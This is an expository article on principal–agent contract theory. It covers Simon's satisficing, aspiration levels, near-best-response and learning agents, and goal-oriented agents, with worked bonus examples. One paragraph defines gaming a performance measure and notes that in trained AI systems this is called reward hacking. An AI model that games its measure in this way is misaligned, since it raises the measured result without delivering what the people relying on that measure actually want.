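# Satisficing and aspiration-level agents in principal–agent models

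## The standard principal–agent model and Simon's alternative

Principal–agent theory is the branch of economics that studies delegation. A principal wants a task done, and an agent carries it out, bears the burden of doing so, and may have interests of its own. Examples include insurers and policyholders, landowners and sharecroppers, and shareholders and a company president. Economists work out what the principal should offer so that the agent, acting in its own interest, does something close to what the principal wants.

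Most principal–agent theory assumes that the agent picks whichever action is best for itself. The social scientist Herbert Simon doubted that people or firms choose this way. He thought they search until they find something good enough. An agent like this may need a different kind of pay, and it may distort the measure that determines its pay more or less than a maximizing agent would.

### The hidden-action model

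In the hidden-action model, the principal sees the outcome but not the agent's action. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, credit the model to Bengt Holmström (1979) and to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1983). The agent has a list of actions, each with a cost. Each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities, and each outcome has a known value to the principal. A contract sets in advance what the agent is paid for each outcome. Payments cannot be negative, so the principal cannot fine the agent for a bad result. Both sides care only about the money they can expect on average.

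The principal moves first and offers the contract. The agent accepts or refuses, and if it accepts it chooses an action. Luck then settles the outcome, and the principal pays. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter, gives the two conditions that any such contract has to meet. Write $T_a$ for the expected payment after action $a$, $c_a$ for its cost, and $\bar U$ for what the agent could get elsewhere. If the principal wants action $a$, then

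$$T_a - c_a \ge \bar U \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_a - c_a \ge T_{a'} - c_{a'} \ \text{ for every other action } a'.$$

The left-hand inequality is the participation condition, under which the agent must do at least as well by accepting the contract as by rejecting it. The right-hand inequality is the incentive condition, under which the action the principal wants must be the agent's own best choice once it has signed. In the version that Dütting and colleagues use, the participation condition is met automatically. The agent always has a zero-cost action and its pay is never negative, so it cannot lose by signing.

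Rasmusen shows that if output depended on effort alone, the principal could infer the agent's hidden effort from output and pay accordingly. Hidden effort becomes a problem when luck also affects output, because a poor result may then come from an idle agent or an unlucky one. A flat wage does not solve this problem, because an agent who is paid the same whatever happens has no reason to work hard.

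In an illustrative example, a project is worth 12 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the agent idles, at no cost, the project succeeds with probability 0.2. Working costs the agent 1 and raises the probability to 0.6, while working hard costs 2.5 and raises it to 0.9. The principal pays a bonus $b$ only if the project succeeds. The agent's expected payoff is $0.2b$ from idling, $0.6b-1$ from working and $0.9b-2.5$ from working hard.

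A maximizing agent compares these three numbers. Working is as good as idling when $0.4b = 1$, at a bonus of 2.5, and working hard is as good as working when $0.3b = 1.5$, at a bonus of 5. So the agent idles below 2.5, works from 2.5 up to but not including 5, and works hard from 5 upwards. The principal has no reason to pay more than the least that secures each action, so only bonuses of 0, 2.5 and 5 are worth considering.

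| Bonus | Agent's payoff: idle | Work | Work hard | Agent's choice | Principal expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2.5 | idle | 2.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | work | 5.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | work hard | 6.3 |

The principal pays 5 and expects $0.9 \times (12-5) = 6.3$. Had it been able to watch the agent, it could have paid 2.5 for hard work and kept 8.3. The missing 2 goes to the agent, which earns more than its effort costs because the principal has to make hard work attractive and cannot simply order it. (No effort goes to waste in this example. With a risk-averse agent there would be a further loss, since the agent would want compensation for a wage that depends on luck.)

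At a bonus of exactly 5, the agent is indifferent between working and working hard. Dütting and colleagues follow the usual convention that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor, on the ground that a slightly larger bonus would settle the matter anyway. That is true for a maximizing agent, but the agent has little at stake. At a bonus of 5.1, the agent gets 2.09 from working hard and 2.06 from working, while the principal gets 2.07 more if the agent works hard. The prediction depends on the agent noticing a difference of 0.03 and acting on it. If the principal offers 4.9, its expected profit drops to 4.26, from 6.3 at a bonus of 5. Dütting and colleagues list this fragility among the shortcomings of optimal contracts, along with the need to know every cost and probability exactly.

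The example is also unrealistic because the success that triggers the bonus is what the principal wants. In most jobs, the measured result is only a stand-in for that. In a case from the same survey, a brand that pays a social media influencer may count how many people view a post when it cares about how many buy. *Gaming* means raising the measured result without delivering what the measure stands for. In trained AI systems, it is usually called reward hacking. Idling, by contrast, lowers both the measured result and the real one. Dütting and colleagues observe that people also change their behavior in response to exams and credit scores, and that an algorithm "cannot measure without changing what it measures". Some of these changes are welcome, as when a student learns the material. Gaming is possible in the example only if we add an action that registers as a success without producing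 the 12, which a maximizing agent will take whenever it pays best.

### Simon's proposal of 1955

Simon's doubts began with a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–35, which he described in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The two agencies that jointly ran the city's playgrounds appeared to agree on the programme's aims, but they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between physical upkeep and play supervision. According to the economics he had learned from books, the managers should have balanced the return on the last dollar spent on each. He concluded that they didn't because nobody could measure either return. The public works administrator judged spending by the state of a green space, while the recreation administrator judged it by what children did there.

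Twenty years later Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, made this a general objection. To choose like the textbook agent, a person must know every option, know the possible consequences of each and their probabilities, and be able to rank all the possible consequences. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity, and he used chess to suggest that they cannot. From a position in the middle of a game, there are about $10^{24}$ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. When he worked through two such positions looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

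Simon's alternative has three parts. First, the agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of grading them finely, and the boundary between the two is its *aspiration level*. Second, it examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one, which is what Simon meant by *satisficing*. Third, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a search that keeps failing will tend to end in something acceptable. Simon also allowed for another response to failure, in which the agent keeps its standard and widens the set of options it considers. He thought of persistent agents as those that rely more on widening the search.

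Simon's running example is the sale of a house by an owner who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both acceptable, though any sensible owner would prefer $25,000. Simon gave more than one reason for treating them alike. Offers may arrive one at a time, so that the owner must take or refuse each before seeing the next. Or money may matter much less to the owner above a certain sum, in which case dividing offers into acceptable and unacceptable is a fair approximation. In the appendix, Simon showed that an owner who knew how likely each offer was on every future day could calculate the best acceptance price for today. That price equals what the house should be expected to fetch if it does not sell today and the owner sets later prices optimally. But the calculation needs nearly complete knowledge of future offers. An owner without that knowledge starts with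 a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

Simon admitted that his theory was weak on *search order*, the sequence in which the agent comes across its options. The market sets the order of house offers, but a chess player chooses which move to examine first, and Simon had "no theory that predicts the order". This is a serious gap for contracts, because an agent that takes the first adequate option will act quite differently depending on where it starts.

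Simon's rule is also hard to apply to uncertain pay. His 1955 procedure accepts an option only if every possible outcome is satisfactory. In the three-action example, suppose the agent wants only to avoid a loss. Idling never causes one, but working leaves the agent 1 worse off whenever the project fails, which happens 40% of the time. The agent therefore idles however large the bonus is. A version more useful for contracts compares the expected payoff with the aspiration level. This gives more sensible behaviour, but it assumes the agent has some of the knowledge of probabilities that Simon wanted to do without.

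Other economists soon tried to treat the idea as a form of maximizing. In his 1961 study of search, George Stigler had a used-car buyer keep looking until another look would cost more than it was likely to gain, which is ordinary maximizing with the cost of looking added. Simon pointed out in his Nobel lecture that his own house-selling calculation had already shown this equivalence. But he objected that a person who cannot work out the best choice is no better able to work out the best amount of searching. He granted, though, that in the long run adapting aspirations might lead to the same choices as optimal search.

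*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of over sixty years of research, distinguishes situations where the options, consequences and probabilities are all known from those where nobody could list them or compute the best choice. It finds that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing in the first kind of situation but can do very well in the second. The hidden-action model is of the first kind. An agent facing three rows of a table has nothing to search for, so settling for less than the best row looks careless. The case for satisficing agents is that people in real jobs rarely know all their options, with the consequences and probabilities of each.

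### What the 1991 article adds

Simon also objected to explaining organisations through contracts. *Organizations and Markets* (Simon, 1991) begins with the neoclassical picture, in which markets are central and actors trade to mutual advantage. Conversable Economist's *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020) reprints its best-known passage, in which a visitor from Mars approaches the Earth with a telescope that reveals social structures. Firms appear as solid green areas, and market transactions as red lines between them. Simon expected the visitor to find an economics built around markets and contracts "rather astonishing". He also noted that when a salesman or a purchasing agent makes a deal, the textbooks assume he acts for the firm, though his own interest "might be quite different".

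According to Naidu's *What Simon Says*, an introduction to the article, Simon replaced self-interested contracting with authority, loyalty, group identity and shared expectations. Part of his evidence was that large organisations, including government ones, are often highly effective although the profit motive affects them only indirectly. This is awkward for a theory in which employers must pay for each result to get effort, but it does not refute the theory, since promotion and the threat of dismissal are also incentives, and effective organisations may use them well.

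Simon's 1955 paper is about how an agent chooses, while this later argument is about what the agent wants. These are separate questions, since a loyal employee might maximize on the firm's behalf and a selfish one might settle for a good-enough option. Simon's account of employment in the Nobel lecture falls somewhere between these questions. An employee accepts the employer's instructions within some range of tasks that the employee finds about equally acceptable. A secretary, for example, has no great preference for typing one letter over another, so the employer can decide later which letters it needs without paying her for each choice.

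### Four ideas under one name

Economists have since used "satisficing" to describe at least four different kinds of agent, only one of which fully maximizes.

Simon's own idea is a stopping rule, under which the agent takes the first option that meets its aspiration level. In the example with a bonus of 5, idling is worth 1 to the agent and the other two actions are worth 2 each. An agent content with 0.8 idles if it considers idling first and works hard if it considers working hard first. It does not maximize, because it never compares two options. The exception is the case that Stigler described and Simon worked out in his appendix, where the agent sets its aspiration level by an optimal calculation. The stopping rule is then how a maximizing agent searches.

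The second idea is indifference among near-best actions. A *near-best response* is any action whose payoff falls within a stated margin of the best available, and *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) gives the hidden-action model an agent who chooses such responses. At a bonus of 5.1 and a margin of 0.05, working and working hard both qualify, so the incentive condition no longer determines which one the principal gets. This agent does not quite maximize, but its choices still depend on the best available payoff. If a new action worth 3 appears, working and working hard are no longer near-best, and the agent abandons both. An agent with a fixed aspiration of 0.8 goes on as before unless it happens to find the new action first. This difference matters a good deal if the new action is a way of gaming the measure.

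A *goal-oriented agent*, by contrast, maximizes fully, but its utility jumps upward when its payoff reaches a set threshold. Suppose the bonus is 4, the threshold is a payoff of 1.5 after costs, and the jump is worth 1.2. Any success clears the threshold and no failure does, so success is worth 5.2 to the agent. It therefore works hard, whereas an ordinary maximizing agent would work, but not hard. If the threshold is 3 instead, the effect disappears, because after the cost of hard work even a success falls short. Much of behavioural contract theory likewise changes the agent's preferences but still assumes that it maximizes. *Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014) analyses an agent that feels losses against a reference point more keenly than gains. Its utility has a kink at that point instead of a jump, and the contract that suits it is a simple two-level bonus. That agent still has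 to meet an incentive condition of the standard form.

Lastly, the agent may learn against a moving aspiration instead of evaluating its options in advance. It acts, then compares the result with an aspiration level that rises after good results and falls after bad ones, a process called *aspiration adjustment*. For example, an agent that works for a bonus of 5 nets 4 when the project succeeds and loses 1 when it fails. A failure may push it towards another action even though working was a good choice. The agent does not maximize at any step. Whether its behaviour eventually moves towards the best action, as Simon thought possible, depends on the learning rule.

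An observer can rarely distinguish these agents from a single choice. Suppose an agent works, but not hard, at a bonus of 5.1, where a maximizing agent would work hard. It may have wanted at least 1.5, rejected idling and stopped at the next option. It may not care about the 0.03 it would gain by working hard. It may be aiming at a payoff of 4 after costs, which hard work would put out of reach even on success. Or it may have tried working, been lucky, and seen no reason to change. To find out which, an observer would have to vary the order in which the agent meets its options, improve the best option, shift the target, or follow the agent through a run of failures.

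## Contracts for an agent that accepts any good-enough action

Suppose the principal in the three-action example faces an agent that follows Simon's stopping rule. Its aspiration level $A$ is fixed, and it applies the rule to the expected payoff of each action. A principal who wants action $a$ must then meet two conditions:

$$T_a - c_a \ge A \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{a'} - c_{a'} < A \ \text{ for every action } a' \text{ considered before } a.$$

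The left-hand condition is the participation condition with the aspiration in place of the outside offer. The right-hand condition replaces a maximizing agent's incentive condition, which requires action $a$ to beat every alternative. The new condition requires only that every action the agent examined before $a$ was unsatisfactory, so the agent ignores actions it has not reached.

### Why more pay can buy less effort

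Suppose the agent's aspiration is 0.8 and it considers idling, working and working hard in order of increasing effort. Idling is worth $0.2b$ to the agent, which reaches 0.8 at a bonus of 4. Working is worth $0.6b - 1$, which reaches 0.8 at a bonus of 3. So for bonuses of at least 3 and below 4, the agent rejects idling and works. From 4 upwards, idling is good enough, so the agent idles without considering working. It never works hard at any bonus, because it always finds a satisfactory action first.

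The principal does best with a bonus of 3, which gives it an expected payoff of $0.6 \times (12-3) = 5.4$. With a maximizing agent, the best bonus would be 5 and the principal would expect 6.3. But this agent idles when offered 5, so the principal expects only $0.2 \times 7 = 1.4$.

Below a bonus of 3, no action reaches 0.8, and the stopping rule alone does not determine what the agent does. The simplest assumption is that the agent turns the contract down. If it took the best of the three actions instead, it would behave like a maximizing agent, and a bonus of 2.5 would be enough to make it work. The principal would then expect 5.7, slightly more than it can get by satisfying the agent.

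Extra pay backfires because the bonus rewards success and an idle agent succeeds one time in five, so raising the bonus raises the payoff from every action, including idling. A maximizing agent compares the payoffs from working and idling, and the gap between them, $0.4b - 1$, widens as the bonus grows. The satisficing agent instead checks whether each payoff meets its aspiration level, and a large enough bonus raises the payoff from idling above that level.

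Adding a flat wage can make this agent stop working. With a bonus of 3.5 alone, the agent works, since idling is worth only 0.7. If the principal adds a guaranteed 0.2, idling is worth 0.9, which is good enough, so the agent idles and the principal's expected profit falls from 5.1 to 1.5. A maximizing agent would not change its choice, because the flat wage raises all three payoffs equally.

The order in which the agent considers its actions matters as much as the bonus does:

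| Search order | Agent's choice as the bonus rises | Best bonus | Principal expects | Principal expects at a bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, work, work hard | works from 3, idles from 4 | 3 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Idle, work hard, work | works from 3, works hard from 3.67, idles from 4 | 3.67 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Work first | works from 3 | 3 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Work hard first | works from 3, works hard from 3.67 | 3.67 | 7.5 | 6.3 |

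If the satisficing agent considers its actions in a favourable order, the principal expects 7.5, compared with 6.3 from a maximizing agent. A maximizing agent has to receive 2 more than its effort cost, while the satisficing agent accepts 0.8 more, provided it doesn't consider an easier action first. So a principal who can influence what the agent considers first, perhaps through training or a default procedure, may gain more from that than from adjusting the bonus.

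To use these results, the principal must know the agent's aspiration quite accurately. With the cheapest-first order and a bonus of 3, the agent idles if its aspiration is 0.6 or lower, works if it is above 0.6 but no higher than 0.8, and refuses the contract if it is above 0.8. The principal can more easily guard against not knowing the search order, since a bonus of 3 gets the agent to work under every order in the table.

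### Satisficing for the long run

The agent in the example chooses once, with full knowledge of its payoffs. In *Satisficing* (1975), Roy Radner studied an agent that satisfices indefinitely while its performance keeps changing. Radner thought economists had taken the assumption of optimal behaviour too far, since nobody was close to knowing the optimal way to run a network of warehouses under uncertain demand, or to administer a mathematics department. He therefore took satisficing as given and asked how well it works over time.

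In his simplest model the agent looks after one activity. On average, performance falls by $\xi$ per period while the agent rests and rises by $\eta$ per period while it searches for improvements. The agent rests until performance has fallen a set distance below its aspiration, which is the level at which its last search ended. Then it searches until performance is back at that level.

A search sometimes overshoots. When it does, the higher level becomes the next aspiration, so the aspiration goes up from time to time and never comes down. If $\bar a$ is the long-run share of time the agent spends searching, performance grows at the average rate

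$$\zeta = \bar a\,\eta - (1-\bar a)\,\xi .$$

Radner proved that if $\zeta$ is positive, the chance that performance ever falls to zero shrinks exponentially as the starting level rises. If $\zeta$ is zero, performance is certain to reach zero eventually. This happens, for instance, when performance can rise by only one unit at a time, because each search then ends exactly at the old level and the agent never builds up a reserve against bad luck. A satisficing agent in this model can last indefinitely only if its searches sometimes achieve more than it was aiming for.

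Radner then considered a manager who has several activities but can attend to only one at a time, a problem he had worked on with Michael Rothschild. On average, activity $i$ gains $\eta_i$ per period when the manager attends to it and loses $\xi_i$ per period when the manager doesn't. Under the rule they called "putting out fires", the manager always attends to whichever activity is doing worst. The manager in effect treats an activity as satisfactory as long as another is doing worse.

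To hold activity $i$ level, the manager must give it a share $\xi_i/(\eta_i+\xi_i)$ of the available time. If these shares add up to less than 1, putting out fires makes every activity grow at the same positive rate, and there is a positive chance that none of them ever falls to zero. Suppose each activity gains 2 when attended to and loses 1 when neglected, so that each needs a third of the manager's time. With two such activities, the manager splits its time equally and both grow by 0.5 per period. With three, the shares add up to 1, and no rule gives a positive chance of survival. Radner and Rothschild showed that, in general, putting out fires can succeed whenever any way of allocating attention can.

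This is a limited defence of a crude rule. The theorem is only about whether survival is possible, so another rule might survive more often or grow faster. The model also has no principal paying the manager, and the manager sees the true state of every activity, so there is no measure to distort.

### Do people stop at good enough?

It is hard to tell from final choices alone whether people follow a stopping rule, because almost any choice is consistent with satisficing if the observer doesn't know which options the person looked at. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, addressed this problem by recording what people would have chosen at each moment as they decided.

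Their subjects, students at New York University, chose among sums of money written in words as additions and subtractions. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option involved either three or seven operations. Most options were worth only a few dollars, but a few were worth much more. In an ordinary version of the task with no time limit, the 22 students who took part failed to pick the best option in almost 38% of rounds. With 40 options of seven operations each, they failed in 65% of rounds, and their choices were worth $7.12 less than the best option on average.

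In the main experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. They were paid for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only after the round. This gave them a reason to keep the best option found so far selected, so the record of their changes showed how their search progressed.

Two patterns in the record match Simon's rule. People nearly always moved from a lower-valued option to a higher-valued one, which suggests that they evaluated each option properly before going on to the next. They also tended to stop once they held an option above a certain value. Caplin and colleagues estimated this stopping value for the 68 students whose changes followed the one-at-a-time pattern much better than random clicking would. It rose from $9.54 with 10 options to $15.54 with 40 for simple sums, and from $6.36 to $10.84 for complicated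 ones. The estimated rule correctly described about 86% of students' decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and about 78% when they were complicated, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The experiment also tested two rival explanations. If people searched for a fixed time, those who found a good option early would have kept looking, but they stopped quickly. If people looked at everything and made arithmetic mistakes, they would have switched to worse options much more often than they did. The error model also predicted failure in 44% of rounds with the longest, most complicated lists, but the actual rate was 81%.

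Search order mattered, as one would expect from the contract example. About half the students worked down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In a further experiment with 21 students, the lists mixed simple and complicated sums, and 11 students tended to start with the simple ones. This gives some support to the assumption that agents consider the easiest action first, though the simple sums were easy to evaluate, whereas idling in the contract example is easy to carry out.

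Studies of consumers give a similar picture. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes as they chose among products. Their subjects chose well among the items they looked at, looked more often at certain parts of the display, and stopped by a rule that was partly satisficing and partly optimal search. *A Satisficing Choice Model* makes a consumer's choice depend on the order in which they evaluate products, and the study collected data on both search and final choices. None of these experiments involves a principal or costly effort. They show that stopping rules describe how people look for a good option, which is only part of what the contract model assumes.

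### The agent that is nearly maximizing

The near-best agent compares all its actions but ignores small differences between them. In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, an action counts as near-best if it falls short of the best by less than the margin $\delta$. The principal does not know which of these actions the agent will take, and plans for the one that is worst for the principal.

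In the example with a margin of 0.5, the principal can rule out idling by making work worth at least 0.5 more to the agent than idling. This requires $0.4b - 1 \ge 0.5$, or a bonus of at least 3.75. (If a gap of exactly 0.5 counted as small, the bonus would need to be slightly higher.) At 3.75, work and hard work are both near-best, so the principal counts on work and expects $0.6 \times 8.25 = 4.95$. Ruling out work as well would take a bonus of 6.67, and the principal would then expect only 4.8 from hard work. The principal therefore does best by paying 3.75 and not trying to secure hard work.

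The table below compares this agent with the maximizing agent and the cheapest-first satisficing agent, assuming the satisficing agent refuses a contract with no satisfactory action. Each cell gives the agent's choice and the principal's expected profit.

| Bonus | Maximizing agent | Stopping rule, aspiration 0.8 | Near-best, margin 0.5, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | work, 5.7 | refuse, 0 | idle, 1.9 |
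| 3 | work, 5.4 | work, 5.4 | idle, 1.8 |
| 3.75 | work, 4.95 | work, 4.95 | work, 4.95 |
| 5 | work hard, 6.3 | idle, 1.4 | work, 4.2 |
| 6.67 | work hard, 4.8 | idle, 1.1 | work hard, 4.8 |

These two departures from maximizing call for opposite corrections. The principal should pay a near-best agent more than the textbook bonus for a given action, because a higher bonus widens the gaps until the agent notices them. With the stopping-rule agent, raising pay above a certain limit is harmful. A principal unsure which kind of agent it has could offer 3.75 and get at least 4.95 from any of the three, but only because the numbers in this example happen to overlap.

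How much can a principal lose to an agent of this kind in general? The paper scales the problem so that the largest possible value to the principal is 1. It writes $\mathrm{OPT}$ for the principal's best profit with a maximizing agent and $\mathrm{SW}$ for the largest total surplus, meaning value minus cost, that any action can produce. The principal's best guaranteed profit with a near-best agent, $\mathrm{OPT}(\delta)$, then satisfies

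$$\mathrm{OPT} - 2\sqrt{\delta} + \delta \;\le\; \mathrm{OPT}(\delta) \;\le\; \max\{0,\ \mathrm{SW} - \delta\}.$$

The proof of the lower bound starts with the best contract for a maximizing agent and gives the agent an extra share $s$ of the profit the principal would have kept. The agent's payoff from each action is then its old payoff plus $s$ times the principal's old profit. Suppose the agent chooses an action whose payoff is less than $\delta$ below the best. Under the old contract, this action gave the agent no higher payoff than the intended one, so the principal's old profit from it is at most $\delta/s$ below its old profit from the intended action. A larger $s$ reduces this loss but gives away more profit. Setting $s = \sqrt{\delta}$ balances the two losses and gives the bound.

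The upper bound comes from the agent's option of doing nothing. To be certain of earning anything, the principal must make doing nothing at least $\delta$ worse for the agent than its best action. The agent therefore ends up with at least $\delta$, and the principal gets at most what is left. In the three-action example, the bounds are about 1.9 and 7.8 in the original units. The true answer is 4.95, so the bounds are loose in this case. The paper proves that they can't be improved in general, except for a term in the lower bound that vanishes as the number of actions grows.

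The paper's main result is an efficient algorithm for finding the best such contract. For every action, the contract must satisfy an either-or condition: the action must be unattractive enough to the agent, or good enough for the principal. With conditions like this, an algorithm usually has to try a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of actions. Here, which half of the condition matters depends on how the action's total surplus compares with a threshold shared by all actions. Ranking the $n$ actions by surplus therefore leaves only $n+1$ cases. The algorithm guesses the agent's best action and the near-best action that is worst for the principal. For every such pair, it solves one linear program per case, which makes 36 small programs when there are three actions.

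The same question is computationally intractable in general Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. A contract problem is easier because a payment costs the principal exactly what the agent gains from it.

The algorithm requires every cost and probability as input. For a principal who knows none of them, the paper offers a procedure that tries contracts from a grid and gradually favours the ones that have done well. In the long run it does about as well as the best contract for a near-best agent, but convergence is slow. With two possible outcomes, the guaranteed shortfall per round shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 64 times as many rounds, and convergence is slower with more outcomes.

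### A learning agent as a near-best agent

An agent may fall short of the best action because it is still learning what its actions are worth. Lin and Chen (2025), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, showed that a principal can treat such an agent as one that chooses nearly best actions. Their agent faces the principal over many rounds and chooses actions with a learning algorithm. Its *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed response throughout. With many standard algorithms, average regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

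If the principal offers the same contract every round, the frequencies with which a learning agent takes each action can be treated as a single randomized choice. The expected payoff of that choice falls short of the best by exactly the agent's average regret. The learning agent is therefore a near-best agent whose margin is its average regret, which shrinks with experience.

The agent in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* never takes an action outside the margin, while the learning agent only has to stay within it on average. At a bonus of 5.1 in the example, working hard is worth 0.03 more to the agent than working normally. An agent that never sacrifices as much as 0.01 will always work hard. An agent with an average regret of 0.01 can work normally a third of the time, which lowers the principal's payoff by about 0.69 per round.

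Lin and Chen found that the principal's loss can be as large as a multiple of the square root of average regret, because the agent may occasionally make a large mistake that badly hurts the principal. The principal can gain much less from the agent's mistakes, at most an amount proportional to average regret. That limit holds only if the agent's algorithm also has low *swap regret*, meaning that the agent could not have done much better by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. Some common algorithms, which mostly favour whichever action has the best record so far, do not have this property. In an example Lin and Chen built about persuasion, where the principal chooses what information to reveal instead of what to pay, the principal does much better against such an algorithm than against a perfect maximizer.

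The result applies to agents that keep learning about all their actions. The stopping-rule agent that idles at a bonus of 5 gives up a payoff of 1 in every round, so its average regret never shrinks. To the principal, therefore, a learner looks more and more like a maximizing agent if it explores thoroughly, but not if it settles on the first satisfactory action.

### Is satisficing just maximizing with search costs?

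In all these models the contract is fully worked out, even if the agent's response isn't. *Satisficing Contracts* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2009) studies what contracts people write when thinking about them takes time. Two partners each invest in a joint venture and may later have to choose between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that might turn out well or badly. Either partner can learn how the risky action would turn out by thinking, but a period of thought succeeds only with some probability, and both prefer to be paid sooner.

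Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a period of thinking settles the matter, and $d$ the value today of one unit received next period. Thinking before choosing is then worth

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)d}$$

times the payoff they would expect if they knew the answer already. Suppose the safe action pays 5 and the risky one pays 10 or 2 with equal probability. Taking the risk blindly is worth 6 on average, and an informed choice is worth 7.5. With $d = 0.9$, partners who have an even chance of finding the answer in each period value thinking first at about 6.8, so they think. With a one-in-five chance they value it at about 5.4, so they gamble.

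When the partners want the same thing and delay would hurt them, they sign at once, leaving a choice open and giving one or both of them the right to make it later. They do this even though they could foresee the choice, describe it and have a court enforce it. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud call such a contract satisficing because it forgoes some gains that partners with no thinking costs would have taken.

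An impatient partner may hand control to a more cautious one to get a quick signature, since the cautious partner can then put off thinking about the choice until it comes up. Leaving the choice open is less attractive if the partners would prefer different actions, because each has reason to hide what it discovers, and whoever has control may use that control against the other. They may then prefer to fix a crude rule in advance, such as always taking the risky action.

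These partners settle for an imperfect contract, but they are maximizing in the sense that they weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit. Their case supports the objection illustrated by Stigler's used-car buyer, that satisficing is just maximizing with search costs included. If that were always true, aspirations would follow from those costs, and we would not need a separate theory of them.

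Radner agreed that in some simple search problems the best policy is to stop at an aspiration level, but he thought this equivalence was fragile. In other fairly simple problems, the best policy has no aspiration level at all, not even one that changes with what the agent has found. The choice experiment raises a similar difficulty. An optimal searcher's stopping value would not have depended on the number of options, but the subjects' stopping value rose substantially with longer lists. It should also have fallen during each round, because the computer was less likely to pay for later discoveries. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this. The subjects did settle for less when the sums were harder, as they would if they took search costs into account.

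In *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, Radner (1996) returned to the objection by distinguishing costly rationality from truly bounded rationality. Gathering information is costly when, for instance, the army has to fire an artillery shell to find out whether it works. Standard decision theory can handle this by counting the shells used as a cost, and it can be stretched to cover the costs of remembering and communicating. Truly bounded rationality means not knowing the implications of what one already knows. Someone who knows the rules of chess has, in principle, all the information needed to find the best move, so the cost of gathering information can't explain why they don't find it.

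The effect of a larger bonus depends on whether the agent's aspiration rises with it. Suppose the agent in the three-action example has considered idling, and considering each further action lowers its payoff by 0.5. It knows roughly what it will find. It will consider working if that is worth at least 0.5 more than idling, which happens at a bonus of 3.75, and will go on to consider working hard at a bonus of 6.67. These are the same thresholds as for the near-best agent with a margin of 0.5, so a larger bonus never reduces this agent's effort. At a bonus of 5, it rejects idling even though idling is now worth 1, because it expects to find something better. The agent with a fixed aspiration of 0.8 idles at the same bonus.

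If an employer raised the bonus from 3.75 to 5 and effort fell, a fixed aspiration could explain the drop, but search costs of this kind could not. An ordinary income effect, in which a better-paid agent cares less about earning more, could also explain it.

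## Contracts for an agent that wants to reach a target

A goal-oriented agent's utility jumps upward when pay reaches a threshold. For example, someone saving for a deposit on a house or a first year of tuition may care a great deal about whether this year's pay reaches a certain sum. The threshold makes this agent work harder, whereas a satisficing agent, who also has a threshold, works less once an easy action is good enough.

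### A utility with a jump

*Goal-oriented agents in a market* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Quérou, 2021) derives contracts suited to this agent. A project is worth $R$ to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success, at a cost of $\tfrac{v}{2}e^2$. The contract sets a base pay $w$, a bonus $\Delta$ for success, and a probability $p$ that the principal pays the bonus after a success. The agent gains an extra utility $k$ if its total pay, before subtracting the cost of effort, reaches a threshold $z$.

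Suppose first that the bonus makes no difference to whether the agent reaches $z$, either because base pay and bonus together fall short or because the base pay is enough alone. One more unit of effort then brings $p\Delta$ in expected pay and costs $ve$, so the agent works up to the point where these are equal. If the bonus does carry the agent over the threshold, each paid success is worth $\Delta + k$ to it. The two cases give

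$$e = \frac{p\Delta}{v} \qquad\text{or}\qquad e = \frac{p(\Delta+k)}{v}.$$

With an effort cost of $5e^2$ (so $v = 10$), $k = 2$, $z = 4$ and no base pay, a certain bonus of 2 leaves the agent short of its threshold, and it chooses an effort of $2/10 = 0.2$. If the principal instead pays a bonus of 4 for half of successes, chosen at random, the agent chooses $0.5 \times 6/10 = 0.3$. Both contracts cost the principal an average of 2 per success, but the lottery produces 50% more effort. An agent that cares only about expected pay would choose 0.2 under both. If a success is worth 4 to the principal, its expected profit is 0.4 with the certain bonus and 0.6 with the lottery.

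Economists usually ignore random bonuses, because a risk-neutral agent does not care whether a bonus is random and a risk-averse agent dislikes the risk. Here the lottery is useful because the principal can't afford to pay 4 every time, and an agent with no chance of reaching 4 has no reason to work. The principal must be able to commit to the odds, for instance by having a third party run the draw.

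Raising base pay can first increase this agent's effort and then reduce it. With a bonus of 3 and no base pay, even success leaves the agent short of its threshold, and it chooses an effort of 0.3. With a base pay of 1, success reaches the threshold, and effort rises to 0.5. With a base pay of 4, the agent meets its goal whatever happens, so effort drops back to 0.3. For the stopping-rule agent, a flat wage could only make idling more acceptable. The jump in utility at the threshold also gives an agent that is just short of it a strong reason to cheat.

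### What competition does to the bonus

Because the goal supplies some of the motivation, a principal that deals with one agent in isolation can offer a smaller bonus. Macho-Stadler and colleagues find that such a principal gives a goal-oriented agent either weaker monetary incentives than an ordinary agent or the same ones. If the project in the example is worth 10, the principal would offer an ordinary agent a bonus of 5 and the goal-oriented agent 4.

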